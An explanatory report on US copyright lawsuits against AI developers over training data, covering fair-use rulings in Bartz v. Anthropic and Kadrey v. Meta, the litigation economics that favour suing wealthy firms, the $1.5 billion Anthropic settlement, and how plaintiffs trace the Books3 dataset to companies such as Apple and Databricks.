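# Why large AI developers are sued for copyright infringement, and how that shapes the models they release

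## How a copyright suit over AI training works

Generative AI models learn statistical patterns from very large collections of existing work and use them to produce text, images, sound or video. Developers gather much of that work from the web, and most of it is under copyright. Since late 2022, authors, newspapers, music companies and artists have sued developers in US courts for copying it without permission. The suits name fairly few companies, most prominently OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Anthropic. University laboratories, nonprofit groups and small start-ups train on much the same web data, but rights holders rarely sue them.

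Plaintiffs may sue large AI developers because those companies can pay. Another possible reason is that plaintiffs can sue only where they can show which works a developer copied, so developers that keep their data sources secret are less exposed than those whose sources are known. Plaintiffs may also target companies whose products compete with theirs, or that discussed buying a licence and then walked away. Judging between these explanations requires knowing which acts count as copying, who may sue over them, how courts set damages, and when the law excuses copying.

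### From crawl to release

A copyright owner has exclusive rights, including the rights to copy a work and to distribute copies to the public. Anyone who does either without permission, whether an individual or a large company, infringes unless an exception applies. Building a language model involves a lot of copying. The US Department of Justice, in its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), divides the process into acquisition, training and output, and notes that each stage may raise its own copyright questions. Storage should also be considered separately, because one important ruling depended on it.

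Acquisition usually starts with a crawl, in which software visits web pages and saves a copy of each one. Many developers skip this step and download a copy of the archive of Common Crawl, a nonprofit that gives its collection away. Meta did this for its Llama language models. About two thirds of the training data for Llama 1 and 2 came from Common Crawl, according to Judge Vince Chhabria's *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025) in Kadrey v. Meta, a case in the US District Court for the Northern District of California. The rest was copied from sites such as Wikipedia and GitHub and from two collections of books.

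Meta downloaded later batches of books by torrent, a method in which a user collects small pieces of a file from many other people's computers and, by default, uploads pieces to others. Downloading can infringe the right to make copies and uploading can infringe the right to distribute them, so a single torrent can lead to two claims. A Meta engineer wrote a script to stop uploads after a download finished, but apparently not during the download. The authors' claim about uploading survived Judge Chhabria's ruling, and *AI Copyright Litigation Update* (Contreras, 2026) reported in July 2026 that the court had scheduled a trial on the remaining issues.

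Judge William Alsup described Anthropic's book collection in his *Order on Fair Use* (2025), a ruling in Bartz v. Anthropic in the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, built a central library of more than seven million pirated books, and later added millions of print books that it bought, cut from their bindings and scanned. Staff planned to keep everything forever, including books they had decided not to train on. It is hard to defend a stored copy as part of training if no model is ever trained on it.

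To train its models, Anthropic's engineers selected books from the library and copied each one again into a training set. They removed headers, page numbers and repeated text from that copy, then converted the result into tokens, which are short strings of characters represented by numbers. The training software copied the tokens repeatedly while the model learned which tokens tend to follow others. Anthropic said it would be impractical even to estimate how many copies it had made. The authors argued that the finished model also held compressed copies of their books, and Judge Alsup assumed for the purposes of his ruling that it did.

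The last stage is output, when a model answering a user may recite a passage from its training data and so make another copy. Anthropic placed filters between Claude and its users, and the plaintiffs in Bartz never alleged that an infringing passage got through. Meta trained Llama not to recite, and neither side's expert could get it to produce more than 50 words and punctuation marks from any of the plaintiffs' books in the suit against Meta. But Meta also publishes Llama's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, for anyone to download. If a court were to decide that weights contain copies of the books, each download might count as distribution. A company that keeps its weights and sells access to the model runs less of that risk, and it can keep adjusting its filters after release.

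### Publicly available, public-domain, licensed and pirated material

Calling training data "publicly available", as developers often do, does little to resolve a copyright suit, because the phrase covers anything that anyone can reach online. A newspaper still owns the copyright in an article it publishes without a paywall. Public-domain material has no copyright owner, usually because the term has run out (in the United States, this now covers works published before 1931). Some works never had protection, such as those that federal employees write as part of their jobs. The early Llama data included two book collections that anyone could download for free. Project Gutenberg consists mostly of books whose copyright has expired, and Books3 was a set of 196,640 books that its compiler assembled from unauthorised copies.

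Licensed material is under copyright, but the owner has agreed to some use of it. The agreement may be a paid contract with one company or a public licence open to everybody. Wikipedia's text and much of the code on GitHub have public licences that allow reuse on conditions such as giving credit. Pirated material comes from copies made or shared without permission. Much of it circulates through shadow libraries, which are websites such as Library Genesis that offer books and papers without the owners' consent. Someone who buys a book owns that one copy and may resell or destroy it, but gets no general right to make more copies.

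Nearly everyone who trains on the open web therefore copies protected work without the owners' permission. If that alone led to lawsuits, there would be thousands of defendants.

### Who can sue, and for how much

Only the owner of a copyright, or of one of the exclusive rights in it, can sue for infringement. For a book, that may be the author, the publisher or both. Evidence in Kadrey suggested that authors, rather than publishers, generally hold the right to license a book for AI training. A website that hosts its users' posts under a non-exclusive licence has no copyright claim over them.

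The owner of a US work must also register it with the US Copyright Office before suing. An owner who registers after the copying began can still sue, but generally cannot claim statutory damages or legal fees unless the registration came within three months of first publication. Established publishers tend to register their books, and large newspapers often register their issues, but most bloggers, forum users and amateur photographers never register anything. So although a crawl copies the work of many millions of people, those with a claim worth a lawyer's time are mostly professional authors and their publishers.

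The Copyright Act lets a plaintiff choose statutory damages instead of proving actual losses. These generally range from $750 to $30,000 for each infringed work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. They are counted per work, not per copy. Anthropic's pirated library held five copies of Andrea Bartz's novel *The Herd*, and the company could owe one award for it, however many further copies it made. The total therefore grows with the number of different works in the data. If the owners of every book in Books3 had registered in time and won, damages would range from about $147 million at the minimum to about $29.5 billion at the wilful maximum.

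A graduate student who downloaded Books3 faces the same range of damages per book as Meta does, at least on paper, but a defendant's conduct matters. Judge Alsup noted that courts consider bad faith when deciding whether infringement was wilful. He also noted that buying a book after pirating it does not remove the liability, though it may affect the size of the award.

One author with one registered novel can win at most $150,000, which would cover little of the cost of suing a large company. In a class action, a few named plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, so the potential damages are much larger. If the judge certifies the class, the outcome binds every member who does not opt out. The plaintiffs in Bartz v. Anthropic proposed one class for pirated works and another for books that Anthropic had bought and scanned, and the case settled for $1.5 billion.

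Meta instead asked Judge Chhabria to decide fair use for the named plaintiffs before considering a class, and he agreed. This spares a defendant the expense of class proceedings if it wins, but the win applies only to the named plaintiffs. Meta won against thirteen authors, and everyone else whose books went into Llama remained free to sue. The technology industry would prefer to keep classes small. According to Bloomberg Law's *Big Tech Group Urges Trump to Intervene in AI Copyright Suits* (2025), the Chamber of Progress, an advocacy group backed by technology companies, asked the Trump administration to oppose the certification of large classes and to argue against "heavily compounded" statutory damages.

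### Fair use and the two orders of June 2025

Defendants in these cases often do not contest the copying. Meta accepted that the writers suing it had shown a basic case of infringement, and relied on fair use, a defence that permits some copying without permission and that the defendant has to prove. A judge weighs four factors listed in the Copyright Act, and may weigh them differently for each use of the same work. Judges Alsup and Chhabria, who sit in the same federal district in California, ruled on fair use two days apart, on 23 and 25 June 2025.

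| Factor | Anthropic: copies for training | Anthropic: books bought and scanned | Anthropic: pirated library | Meta: books for Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and character of the use | Fair | Fair | Not fair | Fair |
| Nature of the work | Not fair | Not fair | Not fair | Not fair |
| Amount copied, given the purpose | Fair | Fair | Not fair | Fair |
| Effect on the market for the work | Fair | Neutral | Not fair | Fair, for lack of evidence of harm |
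| Result | Fair use | Fair use | Not fair use | Fair use |

Both judges found training highly transformative, meaning it serves a different purpose from the original work. People read a novel for pleasure, for example, whereas a language model can edit an email or translate a letter. Both also refused to count the loss of licence fees for AI training as market harm. Judge Chhabria reasoned that an owner always loses a possible fee when someone makes fair use of a work, so counting that fee would decide every case for the owner.

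Judges Alsup and Chhabria disagreed about whether competition from model-written text matters under copyright law. The Bartz authors predicted an explosion of competing books. Judge Alsup answered that they might as well object to teaching schoolchildren to write well, and that copyright does not protect authors from that sort of competition. Judge Chhabria said the analogy didn't fit, because a person with a language model can produce countless competing works in a tiny fraction of the time that writing used to take. He thought this could damage the market for works such as ordinary romance novels or lesser-known biographies, even if the model's output copied nothing from them. This theory is called market dilution, and he expected it to make unlicensed training unlawful in many cases. But the thirteen authors suing Meta had hardly argued it and offered no evidence that Llama was diluting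 sales of their own books, so he ruled for Meta on the record before him.

The judges also disagreed about piracy. In Judge Alsup's view, building a permanent library was a use in its own right, separate from training, and each pirated book in it displaced a sale. Judge Chhabria held that a download must be judged in light of its ultimate purpose, which in Meta's case was training. They disagreed partly because the facts differed. Anthropic had kept books that it no longer meant to train on, while the plaintiffs in Kadrey had no evidence that Meta had used its downloads for anything but training and related tests. But the judges would probably disagree even on identical facts, since Judge Alsup doubted that a company could ever justify pirating a book it could have bought, even if it used the book for training at once and then deleted it.

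Neither ruling binds other judges, and both have received more attention than their legal weight justifies. Judge Chhabria's remarks on dilution did not determine the outcome, because Meta won. Judge Alsup's finding that training is fair use never reached an appeal court, because the parties settled. A third decision, Thomson Reuters v. Ross in Delaware, rejected the fair use defense, but it concerned a legal search tool that did not generate text. Contreras records that an appeal court heard argument in that case in June 2026.

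In the Kadrey order, Judge Chhabria also wrote that where copying harms the market for a work, it could matter a great deal whether the copier was running a business or doing academic research. On that view, a university laboratory is a less attractive defendant than Meta for legal as well as financial reasons.

### The consolidated case against OpenAI

The next big ruling should come from New York. The Authors Guild, a writers' organisation, sued OpenAI there in September 2023, and The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* that a dozen similar cases came together before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan in April 2025. Unlike a class action, this multidistrict litigation keeps the suits separate, with one judge handling their pretrial stages.

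In September 2026 the parties asked Judge Stein for summary judgment, a decision without a trial, on fair use and related claims. The plaintiffs argue that OpenAI infringed by copying their works for training, including from pirated sources, and that its models' outputs can also infringe (Albanese, 2026, *Copyright Infringement Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). OpenAI replies that the training was fair use and the outputs do not infringe. The publishers assert 10.8 million works, according to Rijo (2026) in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*. At $750 per work, damages would be $8.1 billion. The real figure could be much lower, partly because the Copyright Act counts all the parts of a compilation as one work, and the parties could dispute whether a newspaper's articles count separately.

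The US government sided with OpenAI in an advisory brief on 1 September, apparently its first intervention in any of these cases, according to Insurance Journal's *US Government Backs OpenAI in New York Times Copyright Case* (2026). The Justice Department argues that training reveals nothing to the public and so cannot substitute for anyone's article, and that Judge Chhabria was wrong to treat training and output as a single use. As a teenager, Joan Didion typed out Hemingway's stories to learn how the sentences worked, and the department contends that under the dilution theory she would have owed him something each time she published. The department also warns that if training required licences, perhaps only the largest technology companies could afford them.

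That last point is a weak argument in a suit against one of the world's best-funded AI companies, but it is a fair concern for smaller ones. The brief is also narrower than the headlines about it, because the department addresses only training and leaves open the legal questions that acquisition and output may raise. Judge Stein could accept all of it and still let claims over pirated downloads go ahead.

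Albanese counted 52 amicus briefs, which are submissions from people who are not parties to the case, by the deadline of 30 October. Of these, 26 supported the plaintiffs, 18 supported the defendants and eight were neutral. Hendrix reports that Judge Stein approved the filing of 56 on 6 November. Publishers' associations and the screenwriters' unions supported the plaintiffs, while library associations and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, supported OpenAI and Microsoft. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, took a middle position. According to Rijo, it argued that training the models was likely fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in ChatGPT's answers likely was not.

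In October Judge Stein struck from the evidence a study suggesting that AI-written books were displacing human ones. OpenAI had argued that the study's author failed to disclose a funding conflict, which the author denies, and the plaintiffs did not oppose the motion. Without the study, the plaintiffs still have to prove market dilution, the point on which the Kadrey authors lost. Final briefs were due on 6 November, oral argument was to follow on a date not yet set, and no ruling had appeared by early December 2026.

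## The case that wealth attracts the suits

Suits over training data are slow, expensive and uncertain, and most AI developers could never pay what a court might award for copying hundreds of thousands of books. If rights holders and their lawyers sue only when a win would justify the effort, few developers are rich enough to be worth suing, no matter how many have copied the same books.

### What a suit is worth

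A suit is worth filing when the chance of winning, multiplied by the amount the plaintiffs can collect, exceeds the cost of bringing it. Plaintiffs may collect far less than a court awards.

A developer that copied 500,000 registered books without permission would owe $375 million at the statutory minimum of $750 per book, and $75 billion at the wilful maximum of $150,000. If the company is worth $20 million, the plaintiffs can collect at most $20 million either way. If they have a 25% chance of recovering that amount and the case costs $10 million, they lose $5 million on average by suing. At the same odds and cost, suing a company that would pay $1.5 billion to settle gains them $365 million on average. They break even if the defendant can pay $40 million.

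Authors rarely pay the $10 million themselves. In a class action, their lawyers usually work for a contingency fee, paying the costs and taking a share of whatever they recover, or nothing if they lose. The lawyers therefore compare the cost with their own share. Courts in the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, usually start from 25% when setting that share. At that rate, the lawyers need a defendant that can pay $160 million.

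| What the defendant can pay | Average recovery | Recovery minus costs | Lawyers' average fee at 25% | Fee minus costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $5 million | −$5 million | $1.25 million | −$8.75 million |
| $100 million | $25 million | $15 million | $6.25 million | −$3.75 million |
| $1.5 billion | $375 million | $365 million | $93.75 million | $83.75 million |

The class would gain if somebody sued the company that can pay $100 million, but a lawyer working on contingency should turn the case down.

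The $10 million is an assumption, and probably a low one. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), the plaintiffs' lawyers in Bartz v. Anthropic had worked about 22,500 hours by December 2025 and expected to work another 11,900 by February 2027. At hourly rates of $550 to $2,250, those hours come to $27.1 million. The lawyers had also paid $2.6 million in expenses, and the case never reached trial. Hourly rates include profit, so the firms' actual costs were smaller. But if a case did cost $30 million, the lawyers would need a defendant that can pay $480 million.

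Lawyers pay for a case in stages and can drop it early, which weakens this argument. Suppose they could spend $2 million to find out whether the case would survive its first big ruling, and dropped it half the time. Their average cost would fall from $10 million to $6 million, but suing the $20 million company would still lose money.

Fees also stop rising in proportion to the settlement once settlements get large. The Bartz lawyers first asked for $300 million, or 20% of the $1.5 billion settlement, and later cut the request to 12.5%. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín thought even that would be a windfall for the hours they had worked. She awarded $101.6 million, 3.75 times the value of their time and a little under 7% of the fund. A 25% fee on a settlement of about $406 million would have paid them the same. So a defendant's wealth matters a lot to the lawyers up to a few hundred million dollars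 and much less beyond that, although the lawyers could not have known this when they filed.

If such lawyers earn 3.75 times their normal rates when they win and nothing when they lose, they need to win roughly 27% of their cases to earn as much as they would from paying clients.

### Defendants who cannot pay

A defendant is judgment-proof if it is too poor to pay the damages a court would award. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, analysed how this affects people who might cause accidents. Suppose a person who might cause harm L spends x on precautions, which reduce the probability of harm, p(x). Someone who expects to pay for all the harm chooses x to minimise x + p(x)L. Someone whose assets y are smaller than L can lose only y, so they minimise x + p(x)y. As a result, they spend too little on precautions and take part in risky activities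 too often.

The same reasoning applies to how a developer gets its books. Suppose it could buy 500,000 second-hand books for $5 million, or download them from a shadow library and run a 5% risk of a judgment for $375 million. A rich company should buy the books, because downloading them carries an expected liability of $18.75 million. A company with $20 million can lose only that much, so its expected loss is $1 million and pirating is the less expensive choice on average.

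Shavell found that the problem is smaller where liability depends on negligence, because even a poor defendant can then avoid liability by taking reasonable care. Reasonable care doesn't protect developers from copyright liability, because someone who infringes by honest mistake is still liable, though a court may award less.

Shavell was explaining how much care people take, but the limit on what a defendant can lose also affects whom victims sue. Rights holders have little reason to sue a small developer, and the developer has little reason to check its data. If this is right, the developers with the worst data may be among the least likely to be sued.

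Developers can lose this protection as they grow. Anthropic was a few months old when it downloaded five million pirated books from Library Genesis in June 2021. Bartz and two other writers sued in August 2024, and a year later investors valued the company at $183 billion. In the Ninth Circuit, the three-year limit on copyright claims runs from when the owner knew or should have known about the infringement, so a start-up's early downloads can still lead to a suit after the company becomes rich. The timing fits the wealth explanation, but it would also make sense if the suit had to wait for evidence, since the authors' lawyers learned the full extent of the piracy only after they sued and could demand Anthropic's records.

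### Evidence from patent suits

There are too few AI copyright suits for a good statistical test of whether plaintiffs pick defendants for their money, but patent suits offer a larger sample. Some firms make no products and acquire patents mainly to collect money from other companies. Lawyers call them non-practising entities, and critics call them patent trolls. *Patent Trolls* (Cohen, Gurun and Kominers, 2019) matched these firms' lawsuits to the financial accounts of publicly traded US companies and estimated which company characteristics predicted a suit.

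An increase of one standard deviation in a company's cash holdings roughly doubled the chance that patent trolls would target it. Trolls went after money earned in unrelated parts of a business about as often as money from the business accused of infringing, even though profits elsewhere are no evidence that a product infringes a patent. There were also signs that trolls preferred companies less able to defend themselves.

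The study is harder to apply to copyright because of another of its results. Cash was not an important driver of patent suits by companies that make things, such as IBM and Intel, or of other kinds of litigation. Novelists and newspapers sell the work they sue over, so they are more like IBM than like patent trolls. Class action lawyers on contingency are more like trolls, since they are paid only out of what they recover. If the result about trolls applies to copyright at all, it probably applies more to class actions than to suits that a newspaper or music publisher pays for itself.

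### How Bartz v. Anthropic became a $1.5 billion case

The suit against Anthropic concerned only three writers' books until 17 July 2025, when Judge Alsup certified a class. He had ruled less than four weeks earlier that fair use did not excuse Anthropic's pirated library.

The class consisted of the owners of books that Anthropic had downloaded from two shadow libraries, Library Genesis and the Pirate Library Mirror. Each book needed an ISBN or an ASIN, the identifying numbers that booksellers and Amazon use. Its owner also had to have registered its copyright within five years of publication, and either before Anthropic downloaded it or within three months of publication. These conditions kept every book eligible for statutory damages and let the registrations serve as evidence of ownership for the whole class. They also narrowed the case from the more than seven million copies Anthropic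 had downloaded to a final list of 482,460 works. Judge Alsup left out the books from Books3, whose files lacked the catalogue records that made the other two collections easy to match with registrations.

Anthropic could have faced up to $1 trillion in damages, according to *Anthropic reaches $1.5 Billion settlement with authors in landmark copyright case* (Nolan, 2025). That figure assumes roughly seven million copies at $150,000 each, and no court was likely to award it. For 482,460 works, the range was $362 million to $72.4 billion. Some judges have also suggested that enormous statutory awards to a large class may breach due process, the constitutional protection against arbitrary penalties, so an appeal court might well have reduced a verdict in the tens of billions.

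Still, $72.4 billion was more than five times the $13 billion that Anthropic had just raised from investors. A defendant that loses at trial normally has to post security to stop the winner from collecting during an appeal, so even an award that was later reduced could have done great damage. Ed Lee, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told Nolan that a loss had at least the potential for "business-ending liability". Anthropic wrote in a court filing that it was under "inordinate pressure" to settle. It had asked the Ninth Circuit for permission to appeal the class certification and was still waiting for an answer when the two sides signed a term sheet in August 2025. The trial was to start that December.

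Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, and gets none of it back if class members don't claim their share. It also agreed to destroy the files from the two libraries and every copy made from them, unless the law requires it to keep them. It does not have to delete or retrain any model, and it said it had not trained any commercially released model on either library. In return, the class gave up its claims over Anthropic's copying of the listed works for training up to 25 August 2025. Class members can still sue over Claude's output and over anything Anthropic has done since that date.

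Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement pays about $3,000 per work, which is four times the usual statutory minimum and about 2% of the maximum. Tod Cohen, a lawyer at Manatt, noted that the total was less than 1% of Anthropic's valuation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reaches $1.5 Billion Author Copyright Settlement*. Luke McDonagh, a law professor at the London School of Economics, told Nolan that a firm valued as highly as Anthropic could afford $3,000 per work, but that smaller firms might not be able to. At that price, a settlement covering 7,000 books would exceed the entire value of a company worth $20 million.

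Judge Martínez-Olguín, who had taken over the case from Judge Alsup, gave final approval on 20 July 2026. By April, rights holders had claimed 440,490 works, or 91.3% of the list. There were only 350 valid requests to leave the class, covering 1,802 works, and those owners may sue separately. Many objectors said $3,000 was too little when the law allows $150,000. Judge Martínez-Olguín replied that they had not weighed the risk of losing outright, or of years of appeals. She also mentioned that a defendant's finances might change, which is the judgment-proof problem again. A company that could pay $1.5 billion in 2025 might not be able to several years later.

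Anthropic is paying its $1.5 billion settlement in four instalments: $300 million by October 2025, $300 million after final approval, $450 million by September 2026 and $450 million by September 2027 (AI Law Wiki, *News Anthropic 1.5B Settlement 2026*). It made the third payment in August 2026. The fourth falls due early if Anthropic raises enough money (AllMind, *Anthropic IPO Preview*). In November 2026, its initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of its shares on the stock market, raised $81.3 billion, which made the last $450 million payable within 30 days (Entangled Text, *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors*, 2026).

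The administrator expected to send the first payments in the week of 23 November, according to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website. These payments come to about $2,204 per book, roughly 70% of each award, which matches the share of the fund Anthropic had paid in by then. The full award should be a little over $3,100 per book. The fund holds about $1.38 billion after fees and costs, and it is divided among fewer books because some owners never claimed. Authors generally have to share the money with their publishers.

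### What plaintiffs and investors hear about money

Some plaintiffs cite a defendant's wealth themselves. Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell Music sued Anthropic on 28 August 2026 over song lyrics and sheet music, some of it in the same pirated books. The publishers argue in the second paragraph of their *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) that $1.5 billion is "obviously not a large enough settlement" to deter a company with a $2 trillion valuation. They contend that Anthropic regards such payments as a cost of doing business.

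The $2 trillion figure came from a Forbes article about a projected IPO. No investor had paid that price, and a funding round about three months earlier had valued Anthropic at $965 billion. The higher figure helps the publishers because a court setting statutory damages may consider what sum would deter the defendant. Plaintiffs who cared mainly about stopping the copying would have had the same reason to mention it. The paragraph shows that the publishers know what Anthropic can afford, but it doesn't show that they sued because of it.

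The publishers rely at least as heavily on Judge Alsup's findings. In the same paragraph, they say that Anthropic's infringement is now well documented and quote his description of "straightforward piracy but at massive scale". They also name Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Benjamin Mann, a co-founder, as defendants, alleging that Mann downloaded the Library Genesis books himself with Amodei's approval. Naming the founders means a judgment could reach their own assets, but the company has so much money that pressure seems a likelier motive. Anthropic responded that this was the third suit from the same lawyers, according to Fortune (2026).

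An earlier music suit shows how large a claim a highly valued company can face. In January 2026 Universal Music Publishing Group, Concord and ABKCO sued Anthropic for more than $3 billion over some 20,000 songs, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO*. That is about $150,000 per song, which is the statutory maximum for wilful infringement and fifty times what Anthropic agreed to pay per book. The total is still only about 0.3% of Anthropic's $965 billion valuation.

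Companies that sell shares to the public must disclose their main risks, and these now include copyright suits. Anthropic filed the prospectus for its IPO, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October. It told investors that how copyright law applies to AI training "has not been authoritatively resolved" by courts in the United States or elsewhere, according to *Anthropic’s IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data* (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026). Anthropic said it believed in good faith that its acquisition and use of training data were fair use, but warned that it could still be liable.

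Other large developers have become more direct about copyright claims. Alphabet, Google's parent company, used to warn that Google may face such claims over its training data. In its report of 29 October 2026, it said that Google does face them and will continue to, according to PayAuthors' *Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic tell investors the AI copyright claims* (2026).

These warnings are a poor guide to how worried a company is, because lawyers draft them to cover anything that might go wrong. Anthropic's list of risks runs to nearly 100 pages. Investors do not seem to have minded them much. Two weeks after filing, Anthropic planned to raise about $61 billion (Law360, *AI Giant Anthropic Launches Plans For Estimated $61B IPO*), and it ended up raising $20 billion more. It already had $131 billion on hand (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). The Bartz settlement is just over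 1% of that. If a court awarded everything the January plaintiffs want, Anthropic could pay it in cash.

An approaching IPO may still make a company more willing to settle, because investors can price a fixed payment more easily than an open-ended claim. City AM's *OpenAI could face more hurdles for IPO than Anthropic* raised this as a problem for OpenAI, whose largest cases remain unresolved. However, public markets have accepted unsettled legal risks before, as when Uber and Lyft listed while courts were still deciding whether their drivers were employees. A company about to list is probably a slightly better target than an equally rich company that is not, but this effect is hard to separate from that of wealth, since only rich developers can list.

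### Rich defendants can keep fighting

Money also pays for a defence. Just after Anthropic raised $65 billion, AI Musicpreneur, a newsletter for musicians, argued that a company with that much money can litigate for years or settle on terms it likes. Meta could afford to fight the Kadrey lawsuit, and won. The Authors Guild's suit against OpenAI is in its fourth year, and City AM reported that trials could stretch into 2027.

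Losing to a rich defendant can also harm rights holders beyond their legal bills. If an appeals court held that training on copyrighted books is fair use, the ruling would bind every federal trial court in its circuit and protect poor developers as well as rich ones. A rights holder planning many suits might therefore do better to start with a defendant that cannot afford good lawyers.

This objection is only partly right. Suppose a rich company's resistance triples the cost of the suit to $30 million and halves the chance of recovery to 12.5%. If a successful suit would recover $1.5 billion, it is still worth $157.5 million to the class and its lawyers together, after costs. They would lose money only if the chance of recovery fell below 2%. But at 12.5%, a fee like the one in Bartz is worth about $12.7 million on average to the lawyers, which doesn't cover their $30 million. A rich defendant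 with a strong fair use defence can therefore deter lawyers even when copyright holders would gain from a suit.

The odds also change as judges rule. Anthropic's wealth made it worth suing, but the rulings against it led to the payment. It settled about three months before trial, after losing on its pirated library and on class certification. Meta had won on fair use and faced no certified class, so it had far less reason to pay. According to Bloomberg Government, lawyers doubted that other AI companies would follow Anthropic, because the Bartz authors had won several important rulings before they negotiated.

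Some plaintiffs keep suing a company that has little money left. Ross Intelligence, the start-up that built the legal search tool in the Delaware case, shut down in early 2021 and blamed the cost of defending itself against Thomson Reuters. Thomson Reuters continued the suit and won its fair use ruling four years later. It can't have expected to collect much from Ross, which was no longer a competitor, but the ruling could help it against better-funded rivals.

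## The case that traceable data attracts the suits

Thomson Reuters had an advantage over most plaintiffs in AI cases, because it could show what Ross had copied. Judge Stephanos Bibas compared 2,830 Thomson Reuters headnotes, short summaries of points of law, with the legal questions Ross used as training material. He found that Ross had copied 2,243 of the headnotes.

Only the developer of a language model has a full record of its training data, and the lawyers for an author who sues can usually demand that record only once the suit is under way. The complaint must first include enough facts to make the copying plausible, or the judge will dismiss it. If this requirement decides who gets sued, authors will sue the developers whose data an outsider can trace to a particular book.

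### From a pirate site to an Apple model

The novelists Grady Hendrix and Jennifer Roberson sued Apple on 5 September 2025 on behalf of a proposed class of authors. In their complaint, *Hendrix v. Apple Inc* (2025), they trace their books to Apple using only public documents.

The suits start with Bibliotik, a private file-sharing site for pirated e-books. In 2020 the developer Shawn Presser converted its contents to plain text and released them as Books3. He has said publicly that the set represents "all of Bibliotik".

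Books3 then became part of two larger datasets. EleutherAI, a research group, included it in The Pile in December 2020 and stated in the accompanying paper that the books came from Bibliotik. Together, a company that rents out computing power for AI, released RedPajama in April 2023 as a reproduction of the data behind Meta's first Llama model. According to RedPajama's documentation, the script that assembled its "Books" component downloaded Books3 from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and datasets.

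Apple itself disclosed what it used to train OpenELM, a family of small language models it released on Hugging Face in April 2024. Each model came with a model card, a file describing the model and its training data. The neuroscientists Susana Martinez-Conde and Stephen Macknik, who sued Apple in October 2025 over the same data, quote the card in *Martinez-Conde v. Apple Inc* (2025). It lists a deduplicated copy of The Pile and "a subset of RedPajama" among the sources. Apple's paper on OpenELM also has a table of the training data that lists RedPajama's "Books", so the subset included the books.

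The last step in tracing the data is identifying a book with a registered copyright. Books3 contains Hendrix's *My Best Friend's Exorcism*, Roberson's *Sword-Bound*, and Martinez-Conde and Macknik's *Sleights of Mind*.

The plaintiffs don't know when Apple downloaded its copy of Books3, which Hugging Face removed in October 2023, six months before Apple released OpenELM. But if Apple had run the RedPajama script after the removal, it should have had no "Books" component to list.

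The evidence is much weaker for the models in Apple's commercial products. Apple told the news site 9to5Mac in 2024 that OpenELM does not power Apple Intelligence, the set of AI features on its phones and computers. For the models that do, Apple disclosed only three broad sources: licensed data, "publicly available or open-sourced datasets" and pages from its own web crawler. Both pairs of plaintiffs infer that the datasets included Books3 because Apple already had a copy, which is reasonable, but they have no document to support it. They may not need one to win a large award, because statutory damages are available whether or not the model made any money.

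### The same books in other complaints

Authors have followed Books3 to at least seven other companies. In nearly every case they cite something that the company published about itself.

| Defendant | First suit in this group | Model or dataset | Dataset that leads to Books3 | Main public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Databricks | March 2024 | MPT | RedPajama | Tables in blog posts by its subsidiary MosaicML |
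| Nvidia | March 2024 | NeMo Megatron | The Pile | Model cards |
| Salesforce | October 2025 | CodeGen and XGen | The Pile and RedPajama | Research paper, blog post and an employee's reply on GitHub |
| Cerebras | October 2025 | Cerebras-GPT | The Pile | Research paper |
| Together | November 2025 | RedPajama itself | Books3 directly | Its own dataset page |
| Snowflake | November 2025 | Arctic | RedPajama | A third party's post on Medium |
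| Adobe | December 2025 | SlimLM | SlimPajama, made from RedPajama | Adobe's own research |

Three novelists, Abdi Nazemian, Brian Keene and Stewart O'Nan, sued Databricks and Nvidia on the same day. *O'Nan v. Databricks, Inc* (2024) cites two tables in which MosaicML listed "RedPajama—Books" as training data. MosaicML had also said that it trained a story-writing model on "a filtered fiction subset" of Books3, so the novelists did not need RedPajama to link that model to Books3. Against Nvidia, they relied on model cards that named The Pile, as their lawyers at Saveri Law Firm explain in *NVIDIA Accused of Copyright Infringement*.

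Salesforce made its training data unusually easy to trace. In June 2023 it published a table listing "RedPajama-Books" among the data for its XGen models. A user asked on GitHub, a site for sharing code, whether the company would release the training data too. An employee answered the next day with links to RedPajama and The Pile. The novelists E. Molly Tanzer and Jennifer Gilmore quote this exchange in *Tanzer v. Salesforce, Inc.* (2025). They allege that Salesforce deleted the table around September 2023, but the Internet Archive had saved the June version.

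Adobe's link to Books3 runs through two other datasets, RedPajama and SlimPajama. Cerebras, which makes AI chips, removed duplicates and errors from RedPajama and published the result as SlimPajama. Adobe then used SlimPajama to train SlimLM, a set of small models for handling documents on phones. Arthur Kleiner, a business writer, argues in *Kleiner v. Adobe Inc* (2026) that this cleaning did not remove the copyrighted books. By his figures, 52.2% of SlimPajama comes from Common Crawl, which also contains protected work. But authors can identify a registered book by its title and claim one award for it, which is much harder with a scraped web page.

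Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026), a legal guide, treats the first Adobe suit as the start of a wave about "data lineage". In *Tanzer v. Adobe Inc* (2026), Tanzer also sues over Nemotron, a model family that she says Adobe helped Nvidia develop, but here she has no model card or dataset table to cite for where the books came from. She argues instead that the models trained on millions of books and that nobody has announced licences for so many, so the books came from pirate sources such as Anna's Archive, a shadow library.

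Darius James, a novelist and performance artist, sued three companies within about a month, and the strength of his evidence varies a lot. Cerebras named Books3 in its own paper on Cerebras-GPT, and James attached that paper as an exhibit to *James v. Cerebras Systems Inc* (2025). In *James v. Snowflake Inc* (2025), he cites an outsider's article on the blogging site Medium for the claim that Snowflake, a data storage company, trained its Arctic model on RedPajama. Nothing in the case shows Snowflake confirming this, so the suit has little support if the article is wrong.

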